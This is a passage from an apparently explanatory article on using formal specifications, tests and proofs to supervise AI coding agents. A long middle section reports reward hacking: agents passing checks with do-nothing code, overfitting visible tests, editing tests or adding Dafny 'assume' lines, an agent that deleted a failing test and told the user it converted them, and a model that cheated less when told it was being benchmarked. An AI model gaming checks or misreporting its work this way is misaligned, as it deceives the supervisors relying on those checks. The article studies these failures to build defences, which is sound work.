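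The researchers drew ten programs per task from each of three models. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically and were wrong on 10% to 16% of tasks. When the descriptions were deliberately vague, incomplete or contradictory, the share rose to between 23% and 55%. The models date from 2025. Stronger ones probably misunderstand clear requests less often, but they may not vary their readings of a vague request any more than these models do.

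Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks a question whenever its candidate programs disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% it reached with the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. Other questions did not address the actual mistake. If two programs share a mistake and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the tool asks only about empty lists.

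Drawing more candidate programs helps a little. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of original MBPP tasks with a unanimous wrong answer fell from 11% with ten programs to 8.5% with 25. Supervisors can also use their knowledge of the subject to add their own cases. An accountant who has seen a customer enter the same account twice can ask about that case even if all the candidates handle it the same way.

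### Naming the open question first

Another remedy is to identify open questions first instead of waiting for a disagreement. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, has a language model list what a request leaves open, then write two throwaway programs that differ on one listed point. The tool runs both to find an input that gives different results, and a person chooses between them. For the transfer, one program might refuse a self-transfer and the other might accept it and leave the balance unchanged. The supervisor would see "Ana has 100 and pays herself 30" with the results "refused" and "accepted, balance still 100".

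Mitsui calls the saved answer a decision pin. It serves as both an instruction to the agent that writes the real program and a test of that program. In 40 small tasks, each with one decision deliberately left open, two models found an input that distinguished the two readings for 92.5% of the decisions. The pins captured the intended decision in 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with the other. Ordinary generated tests were much less reliable. Of 600 test suites, 43% had no test that distinguished the two readings.

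The list of open questions can become long. When Mitsui asked a model to review the requirements for ambiguities, the model found the planted one in all 30 reviews, but a typical review listed seven points. Somebody has to decide which are worth a supervisor's time. A question that nobody lists stays hidden. Mitsui evaluated the pins but not how well people answer the questions, so it is unclear how many a supervisor would answer carefully.

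### From programs to logical requirements

Fakhoury and colleagues hoped to extend TiCoder to property-based tests, preconditions and postconditions. Later systems apply parts of the idea to logical specifications but leave less of the choice to a person.

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. An SMT solver then looked for states on which the translations disagreed. In their example, the dialysis fluid must stay between 33°C and 40°C. One translation allowed both limits, another allowed neither, and a third allowed 40°C but not 33°C, so the solver returned 33°C and 40°C as cases where the translations disagreed.

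Twelve of the 64 requirements had translations that disagreed. An engineer could settle most questions of this kind quickly, but in this system a language model rewrites the requirement until the translations agree, and the user reviews the result. After the rewriting, each of the 12 had a single meaning. That meaning could still be wrong, and a user who sees only the final wording may never realise there was a choice. Showing the user the two temperatures first would be safer.

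An agent can also ask the developer questions in ordinary words, though the benefits so far are uneven. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent asked up to three or ten questions before another model wrote a precondition and postcondition in Lean. A language model that had the correct specification stood in for the developer. With questions, the best combination of models improved from 59.3% to 65.6% correct over 189 tasks, but some combinations did worse than without them, mostly because of faulty postconditions. A model can still mistranslate a correct answer into Lean, and a supervisor who can't read Lean would need concrete cases to notice.

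Judging by examples is harder for whole programs. Lahiri notes that TiCoder has to generate many candidates to find where their behavior differs, which becomes expensive for large pieces of code or tasks involving several functions. As answers accumulate, one can also undermine another. Mitsui describes a rule that silently overturned an earlier decision. Two language models each compared the wording of the two rules five times and never found the conflict, but rerunning the saved case exposed it.

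## How accurate machine-written specifications are

A supervisor who can't write a contract or a temporal formula will usually get one from a language model. The danger is that the notation will be valid but mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older test of language models on PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Up to 96% of the models' output was valid, but GPT-4o's output had the right meaning only 25% of the time. A compiler alone can't check whether a specification has the intended meaning, so most researchers use tests.

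### Scoring a specification against tests

Each test pairs an input with a correct output. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts every pair. Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, where the wrong outputs are made by altering the correct ones. Lahiri points out that neither measure requires any code, so a supervisor could have both results before the agent starts work.

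Take a transfer from an account holding 100 to one holding 50, and a weak specification: the balances must add up to 150, and neither may be negative. The correct results are 70 and 80 for an amount of 30, and 100 and 50 for amounts of 130 and −30. The specification accepts all three, so it is sound for these tests. Here is how it handles six altered results:

| Amount | Altered balances | Mistake | Weak specification |
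|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 and 50 | The money disappears | Rejects |
| 30 | 100 and 50 | The code refuses a valid transfer | Accepts |
| 30 | 60 and 90 | The code moves 40 | Accepts |
| 130 | −30 and 180 | The payer goes into debt | Rejects |
| 130 | 0 and 150 | The code moves whatever is there | Accepts |
| −30 | 130 and 20 | The receiver pays | Accepts |

Its completeness is 2 out of 6, or 33%. A stricter specification, which requires that a valid amount be transferred exactly and that any other amount change nothing, rejects all six. A specification can also look reasonable but be unsound, meaning that it rejects correct behavior. For example, "The payer's balance falls by the requested amount" requires a balance of −30 when a payer with 100 requests a transfer of 130, so it rejects the correct balance of 100.

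The completeness score depends heavily on which mistakes are chosen. If the only mistakes had been the vanishing money and the debt, the weak specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make, and considers this the harder part of the job.

Even so, these scores can expose errors that experts miss. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays, `a` and `b`. With the variables renamed, so that `common` is the result, it amounts to this:

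```dafny
ensures forall e :: e in common ==> InArray(a, e) && InArray(b, e)
ensures forall m, n :: 0 <= m < n < |common| ==> common[m] != common[n]
```

In English, the specification requires that everything in the result be in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3], but the specification also accepts an empty list. An empty list contains nothing that could break either rule, so a function that always returned one would pass.

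Replacing `==>` with `<==>` in the first line corrects the specification. The result must then contain every element that is in both arrays and no others, so the empty list fails because it lacks 2 and 3. Across the whole evaluation, automated scoring revealed three mislabelled specifications and two with inconsistencies caused by copying errors.

The Dafny contract for the transfer also depends on `<==>`, in the line `accepted <==> 0 < amount <= old(balance[from])`. With `==>` instead, a function that refused every request would satisfy the whole contract.

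### Whole problems: AuXSpec and Expecto

Many logical specifications can't be run directly on a test because they cover infinitely many values. AuXSpec, a system for the language Lean, therefore has a model write each postcondition twice, as a logical statement and as a small program that returns true or false. The tests run on the program, and a separate proof can show that the two versions agree.

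*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test models on 300 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A specification succeeded if it compiled, passed the tests and was judged by other language models to match the problem description. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 57.7% of first attempts and on 81.3% of problems within four attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 29.8% and 59.7%. Special training raised a much smaller model's first-attempt success rate from 4.5% to 65.7%, so low scores partly reflect a lack of training with the format.

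Many of the failures would do a supervisor little harm, because a specification that doesn't compile is obviously unusable. Wrong specifications that pass every check are worse. To estimate how common they are, two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications from their trained models and confirmed that 90 were correct. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

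In all ten errors, the precondition left out a restriction stated in the problem, such as a range of values or a time format, while every postcondition was right. This fault is fairly mild because it doesn't allow wrong answers, though it requires the code to handle inputs that nobody will send, which may make a proof harder or impossible.

The 300 reference problems, which models had written, also contained errors, even though they had passed the tests and the model judges. One of the researchers then compared every problem with its description by hand and found errors in 21, and a failed proof exposed a 22nd. Of the 23 errors, 10 were in the reference programs and 13 in the specifications. For nine of the specification errors, a proof had already established that both versions of the postcondition agreed, but both were wrong.

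Careful reading also missed errors that proofs caught. One postcondition contained a clause of the form `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`. Lean groups this as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, although it appears to mean that, for every position `i` in a list of length `n`, A is true exactly when B is. For a position beyond the end of the list, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must be true too, even though there is no data there. The postcondition therefore rejected every possible output.

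Expecto, a system by Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, breaks a description into small named rules and has a model formalise them one at a time. After each step, an SMT solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still accept three example cases. For the final result to count as a success, it had to accept all the correct outputs and reject more than half of the altered ones. (Lee and Heo call the former property completeness and the latter soundness, the reverse of the usage here.)

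With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, Expecto succeeded on 103 of 164 basic programming problems and 59 of 127 competition problems. Endres and colleagues' two prompts for writing assertions succeeded on 86 and 83 of the same basic problems, and on 24 and 21 of the competition problems.

The specifications that failed were often too weak. One competition problem asks whether two squares intersect, and the model's assertion required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO". The pattern was stronger on 501 Java methods connected with real bugs. Expecto's specifications caught the bug without rejecting correct behaviour in 42 cases. In another 401, they accepted all the correct behaviour but also the bug, so a supervisor would have seen no false alarms and might have concluded that the code was fine.

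### Single sentences

Models write more accurate specifications when they have less to translate. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), models turned single sentences about Java methods into executable assertions. One sentence said that an item inserted into a list at a valid index will then be at that index. A faulty translation counted only the positions of existing items as valid, so it didn't cover adding an item at the end of the list.

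On 96 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on the first attempt 90.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 88.5%. But a model had written the English sentences from the correct assertions, so they were probably more regular than what people write. The open model GPT-oss got 85% of 416 such sentences right, compared with 74% of 39 that one of the researchers wrote.

The results were worse when the sentence and the code disagreed. GPT-oss was right on 60% of 20 sentences when the code contained a planted bug. It was right on 55% of 66 sentences that deliberately misdescribed the code, compared with 17% for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues suspect that models are biased towards assertions that look valid.

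A supervisor most needs an accurate translation here. As with the invariants from ClassInvGen, a rule that a model fits to faulty code will hide the bug. Writing the specification before the code exists would avoid this problem. But the evidence for leaving the code out of the prompt is mixed, because GPT-4's postconditions in the earlier study caught more bugs when the prompt included the faulty code.

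### Contracts that exclude every input

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Type-checking* that a contract can get perfect scores and still be useless. They wrote several contracts for a function that takes any whole number x and returns any larger number y. The test inputs were −1, 0 and 1, each paired with two correct outputs (x + 1 and x + 2) and two wrong ones (x and x − 1).

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
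|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No call can meet the precondition in the bottom row, so any code satisfies that contract. The scores for correct and wrong outputs don't reveal this because they test only the postcondition. A supervisor can catch it by checking whether one ordinary case, such as a transfer of 30 from an account holding 100, meets the precondition.

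Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models write overly strict preconditions like this. The faulty preconditions in the AuXSpec review allowed too much instead.

They also found that a failing score may have nothing to do with the specification. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 problems from Verina, a hand-made collection for Lean, 357 of 469 failures came with an error in the scoring software. The reference specifications can also be wrong. One reference for the area of a triangle, from another collection, restricts the answer only when the base is zero, so it would accept an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. The model's specification correctly required 3, but comparing it with the reference could have counted against it.

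### Does the formalism make a difference?

The available figures for recent Claude models suggest that accuracy falls steeply from short contracts to models of whole designs. The last row comes from the ALIAS test of TLA+ described earlier.

| Formalism | What the model had to specify | Model | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract checked at run time, in Java | One sentence about a method | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% |
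| Contract for proof, in Lean | A problem from Verina | Claude Opus 5 | 78% |
| Contract for proof, in Lean | A LeetCode problem | Claude Opus 5 | 58% |
| Model of a design, in TLA+ | A whole system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% |

These tasks differ in size, notation and scoring rules. A model of a design can also go wrong in more ways. For example, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) mentions leaving out a fairness rule, a condition that prevents the system from ignoring a possible step forever.

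Lee and Heo provide a fairer comparison because they used the same model and descriptions for each notation. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote each specification in a single step in a language similar to Dafny, it succeeded on 74 of the basic problems, slightly fewer than with Python assertions, and 28 of the competition problems, slightly more than with Python assertions. Expecto's step-by-step method made a much larger difference than the notation, raising the totals to 103 and 59.

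Property-based tests don't fit in the table because researchers score them by the bugs they find, as Jing and colleagues did. There is too little research on refinement types for a comparison.

### A second model as a checker

A second model can check a specification written by the first, but how much this helps depends on whether their errors are independent. If each model misreads one request in ten, both misread the same request only once in a hundred when their errors are independent. If they always misread the same requests, that rises to one in ten, and the second model adds nothing.

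Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer, or use the same base architecture. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims, and both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. Looking for contradictions in their answers exposes some of these errors, but not those where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

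*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic check work against lists of requirements. On average, the models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Checking a specification is a different task, but the low overlap is a good reason to choose a checker from a different developer than the model that wrote the specification.

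*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes the same requirement in two different languages, in the hope that it will make different mistakes in each. This made shared errors less common, but two specifications could still agree and be wrong. On basic problems, 25.2% of pairs of wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning when both were in one language, compared with 21.9% when they were in different languages. On competition problems, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

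The model judges in AuXSpec seldom objected. The one that compared specifications with the problem descriptions rejected 3.8% of those it saw. The judges had passed every specification error later found by people or through proofs, which was partly inevitable because a problem entered the collection only after they approved it. More worryingly, some rejections still led to faulty specifications. In one case, a judge named a real defect and then accepted the same defect on a second reading. In two others, a justified rejection led to a repair that introduced a new error. An agent that keeps resubmitting a specification until a judge approves it may therefore end up with a bad one.

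### A round trip through English

Another way to check a specification is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original request. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), the model that writes the English never sees the request, so it can't repeat it. A separate model then decides whether the two texts describe the same guarantees. To test such tools, Amster and Baker assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny, Lean and two other proof languages.

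*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a step by translating the English generated from the specification back into logic, so that formal tools can compare the two logical versions. If they differ, at least one translation changed the meaning. The specification may still be wrong when they agree, because both translations into logic can contain the same mistake.

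Liu and colleagues tested how well round trips distinguish correct translations from incorrect ones, using GPT-oss as the judge. In pairs with one of each, a simple round trip scored the correct translation higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model directly, without a round trip, reached 62%. Their best version reached 66% by comparing the two texts clause by clause and giving the model information about the code. A stronger judge might do better, but these results are too weak to rely on.

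In the list example, the round trip missed a fault in one translation, which crashed if the inserted item was null. The translation received full marks because its English description matched the original sentence perfectly, as neither mentioned null. Running the assertion on automatically generated inputs exposed the fault. The round trip did catch the translation that left out the end of the list, since its description contained the words "less than".

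A round trip also can't reveal anything missing from the request itself. The transfer's first requirement specifies only which amounts to refuse. One model could translate it as `accepted ==> 0 < amount <= old(balance[from])`, and another could translate that back into "the function accepts a transfer only if the amount is positive and the balance covers it". This matches the original requirement, but a function that refuses every transfer would satisfy both.

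### Intent that nobody wrote down

Each of these scores relies on a substitute for the user's intent, such as a set of tests, a reference specification or a written description. The descriptions are also unusually thorough. A LeetCode problem states the permitted range of each input and gives worked examples, while a user who wants a transfer function may type a single sentence. Lahiri distinguishes translating a complete text into logic from capturing the intent behind an incomplete one, and the studies above mostly measure the first. A specification could score 100% on tests of the transfer function's four requirements and still permit a self-transfer that the owner of the accounts would have forbidden, because none of the tests includes one.

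Supervisors can supply some of the missing information as examples, which seem to help. When Wang and colleagues added test cases to the prompts for Verina's problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt score rose from 42% to 85%, and Claude Opus 5's from 78% to 86%. Some of this gain may have come from showing the models cases that also counted towards their scores. In Expecto, three examples per problem raised successes on competition problems from 40 to 59.

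## How an agent can satisfy a specification without doing the task

A flawed specification does no harm if the agent writes the right code anyway, but the agent may stop at wrong code that satisfies it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, whether the agent knowingly breaks the user's instructions or takes a shortcut that few people would call dishonest. The agent's motive matters when choosing a model, but to repair the specification, a supervisor has to know which part of it allowed the wrong code.

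### Where a check gives way

The plainest fault is a condition that is too weak. Suppose the only rule for the transfer is that the total of all balances must not change. This function obeys it:

```python
def transfer(payer, receiver, amount):
    return True
```

The function reports success but moves no money. Checking the rule on more inputs, or proving it for all of them, won't expose the problem, because the function satisfies the rule.

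An assumption that can never hold is harder to see. Suppose someone wants the Dafny contract to exclude overdrawn accounts but writes `requires balance[from] < 0`, which allows only overdrawn accounts. `Valid` already requires every balance to be zero or more, so no call can meet both preconditions. Dafny therefore accepts any method body, including one that does nothing.

Test inputs can also be too narrow. The generator in the property-based tests stops at 1,000, so code that ignores larger amounts passes every run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an extreme case, visible-test overfitting, in which the agent tailors the code to the inputs and expected outputs it can see. If the only test is the transfer of 30 that leaves 70 and 80, a function can pass by setting the balances to 70 and 80 every time.

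Sometimes the agent can edit the specification or the checker. *The Verification Horizon* uses the name test-oracle tampering for changes to expected outputs, assertions or the list of tests to skip. In Dafny, one added line has a similar effect:

```dafny
assume balance[from] == old(balance[from]) - amount;
```

Dafny takes an `assume` statement as true without proving it, so the postcondition about the paying account succeeds whatever the code does.

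The code may also fail to follow a correct model. An agent could merge `Read` and `Write` into one step in the TLA+ model, show the supervisor that TLC finds no violation, and then write a program that reads the balance in one step and changes it in another. TLC's result would be correct for the model but would not apply to the program the bank is running.

All the formalisms are open to weak conditions and to editing. They differ on the other three faults:

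| Fault | Contract checked at run time | Proved contract | Property-based test | Refinement type | Model of a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible assumption | The first call fails | Open | Hypothesis reports an error | Open | Open |
| Narrow inputs | Open until real use | Closed | Open | Closed | Open beyond its bounds |
| No tie to the code | Closed | Closed for the proved code | Closed | Closed for the checked code | Open |

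A proof covers the inputs that narrow testing misses, but it can't make up for a bad specification, because the verifier takes the specification as given. If the specification makes impossible assumptions, a proof is even worse than running the program at exposing the mistake. With run-time checks on, the mistaken precondition about negative balances stops the first customer's transfer, whereas a verifier never calls `Transfer`. Dafny would expose the mistake by rejecting a call from other proved code, but it doesn't check calls from a banking website written in an ordinary language.

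### How often agents game their tests

Nearly all the measurements concern example tests or similar automatic scoring. No published study appears to have compared how often the same agents game example tests, properties and proofs on the same tasks. The rates therefore show how much a supervisor should worry about gaming, but not how much changing formalism would reduce it.

The newest independent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%.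 Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These are ordinary agent tasks, and not all of them involve programming. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted files that another team was still using. The rates won't carry over exactly to code, but they range from under 1% to over 60%, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

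A low cheating rate in a test may also understate how often a model cheats at work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports on a set of environments with tempting shortcuts, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 may behave better when it has reason to think it is being measured than it does at work.

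Agents also seem more likely to cheat when they see other agents' cheats accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting cheats did little to prevent more, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect of seeing a cheat accepted carried over to a new problem with no submissions on record, where 70% of the agents that had previously seen one accepted took a shortcut, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had no submissions.

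The agents' cheating was mostly not an honest mistake. Newsroom America's news summary *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) explains that the exercises contained a faulty test, which the agents were told not to work around and could report instead. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the fault in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In one team experiment, just 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only legitimate work.

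In a smaller trial, cheating did not spread. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, but none removed it. Mawer's explanation is that agents learn to cheat from the rules for accepting work, not from the surrounding code. The two results are compatible because Vaid's agents could see which submissions had been accepted. A supervisor who approves anything with a passing report may therefore encourage cheating more than a hack left in the code does.

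Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. The note makes this look more like concealment than oversight. Only 45 of the 3,607 unverified complaints that Reward Hacking in the Wild lists in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* are about test tampering, but users can complain only about tampering they notice.

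Even researchers find it difficult to count how often agents cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that studies usually rely on human inspection or on a language model as judge, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni's benchmark instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. Agents seem to cheat more on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

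### Large programs and impossible tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured failures that passing tests can hide in larger programs. Agents built 30 systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. They could see tests of individual features, but not tests that used those features together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the result and filter it. The written requirements covered both individual and combined use.

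Every model could pass almost all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. The gap grew with the size of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

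Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh. An agent that tries honestly to combine two features and fails produces the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is consistent with lack of skill causing much of the problem. In at least one case, though, the agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. For a supervisor, a database that can't combine its features is unfit for use whatever the reason.

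Tasks with no honest solution separate gaming from incompetence more clearly. Developers report results on some of these tasks in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when instructed not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively.

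In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used the same idea earlier and in more detail. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written requirements. In some tasks they changed one expected value, so a test might require 3 when the right answer was 2. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written requirements, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw, so an agent could pass only by disobeying these instructions.

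When one value in the tests was changed to make the tasks impossible, GPT-5 passed 76% of those drawn from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. With contradictory tests, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised the test and returned the expected result. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably cheat less, but the difference between short problems and real projects is large enough that a single rate quoted by a developer could mislead.

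### Proofs that establish very little

In published work on formally verified code, specifications that require too little seem to be a bigger problem than agents that defeat the verifier. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 small problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

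The equivalent for the transfer would be to delete all seven `ensures` lines. Dafny would still check that the code finishes and never looks up a missing account, but it wouldn't check what happens to the money. The method's prompt included a sample program without postconditions, and the model was imitating it, not cheating. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting "verified" as a single number.

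Their own system, which also uses Claude Opus 4.7, requires each proved component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its proved programs on one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% on another. In their example of how this can happen, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only an answer of zero or more. A function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets that specification.

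*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports an inspection of randomly chosen successes in Dafny, Verus and Lean, in which about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. When a Dafny specification was weak, models gave trivial solutions, which the researchers considered correct because they met the specification. Breen and colleagues revised 14 draft contracts in their collection of 250 Dafny problems before release, after a language model flagged them as not matching the problem. In both cases the person or model that wrote the contract made the mistake, so neither figure counts as gaming by an agent.

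Added assumptions are more suspicious. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls them a common way for models to cheat in Verus. In one example, a function had to return true exactly when every number in a list was below a limit. The model's only proof was an `assume` statement at the end stating that they all were. Programmers also use `assume` as a placeholder while they work on a proof, so one left in the code isn't always an attempt to cheat, but either way the code hasn't been proved correct.

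### Defences and what they cost a supervisor

The easiest defence is to put the specification where the agent can't change it. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them and still did well on the original tasks. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code to suit particular tests. The checker needs the same protection. *Truthgate* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the project as the agent leaves it, which a cheating agent controls. A programmer can set up a separate copy of the project once, and after that the supervisor has nothing extra to read.

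Proof languages are more awkward, because the contract and the code usually share a file that the agent must edit. A tool can compare the specification before and after the agent's edits, as *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes. The comparison should include helper definitions such as `Valid`.

A locked specification may be wrong, so the agent also needs a way to object. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human. The cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's rate on short problems from 92% to 1%, though only from 66% to 54% on the larger tasks. A supervisor who can't program can write such an instruction in plain English, but they then have to settle the agent's objections. Some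 of these will be real questions about what the supervisor wants, such as whether to allow a self-transfer.

The supervisor can check that the assumptions can be met by having an agent write a short Dafny method that calls `Transfer` on an ordinary case, such as Ana sending 30 of her 100. If Dafny rejects the call, something is wrong with the preconditions. A precondition can allow this call and still be too strict, so it helps to add an edge case, such as Ana sending all 100. A tool can also have the verifier try to prove a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. This check would have exposed the contradictory definition in the LiquidHaskell study, which could not be found by searching for the word `assume`.

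Deliberately broken programs test whether the conditions are strong enough. They serve the same purpose as the altered outputs in a completeness score but are easier to think of. For a money transfer, they could include a program that does nothing, one that refuses everybody, and one that takes the money and never delivers it. The supervisor can describe them in English, have a model write them, and check which ones the specification fails to reject. Breen and colleagues tried this on their Dafny contracts. No placeholder program passed. In the 234 cases where they could alter a program to return a constant or empty result, none of the altered programs passed either.

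This evidence is a little weaker when it comes from a verifier, because a broken program may fail verification only because the solver stopped without an answer. Running the postcondition on the broken program's output avoids this problem. Vempaty and colleagues offer a much quicker check, which takes under ten milliseconds and only looks for a postcondition that mentions something defined in the specification. It would have flagged the programs without postconditions. But if `Valid` were part of the specification, the check would also accept a transfer contract whose only postcondition was `ensures Valid()`, even though a function that does nothing would satisfy it.

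Hiding some of the checks makes it hard for an agent to write code just to pass them. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* cut the cheating rate almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less information. Property-based tests are a compromise because the agent can read the rule but can't know which random inputs the tool will draw. The *SpecBench* results suggest hiding properties that combine several operations, for example that sending 30 to Ben and having him send it back restores both balances. A programmer, or a domain expert who programs a little, has to write these extra properties. They also become less effective with use, because the agent learns more about a hidden property each time the supervisor explains a failure.

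An agent that has failed without cheating may also start taking shortcuts if it has to keep trying. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average success rate of the models in *ImpossibleBench* from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and their average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones. A supervisor could reasonably ask an agent to report back after a few failed attempts.

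A proof should also come with a list of everything the verifier assumed without proof. Breen and colleagues checked each solution for `assume`, for `{:extern}`, which marks code written outside Dafny, and for `{:verify false}`, which turns off verification for part of a program. Dafny's `audit` command produces this kind of report. Anyone can see whether the list is empty, and a supervisor who can't judge an entry can refuse every assumption the agent added and ask for a proof instead. Refusing won't work for the contracts of ordinary libraries, so a programmer should review those.

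Nothing on this list connects a TLA+ model to the program. To connect them, somebody has to run the real code against a reference version, as Amazon does with its storage nodes. A non-programmer would need help setting this up.

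## Specifications in coding-agent products and projects

Some coding tools now have an agent write a specification before it writes any code, a practice called spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes the specification as the source of truth, with code generated from it or checked against it. The practice has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 search of the code-sharing site GitHub that found specifications of this kind in 85,300 public projects. One automatic app generator produced almost 14,000 of these. Nearly all the specifications dated from 2025 or 2026.

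Most specifications in coding-agent products and projects are plain prose, so no ordinary program can check code against them. But Amazon's coding tool Kiro turns some requirements into property-based tests.

### Kiro, from request to test

Kiro first rewrites the user's request as requirements in EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a form of English with fixed sentence patterns. For the transfer function, they might be:

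```
WHEN a customer requests a transfer of a positive amount
that the paying account can cover,
THE SYSTEM SHALL move exactly that amount to the receiving account.
```

IF the amount is not positive or exceeds the paying account's balance,
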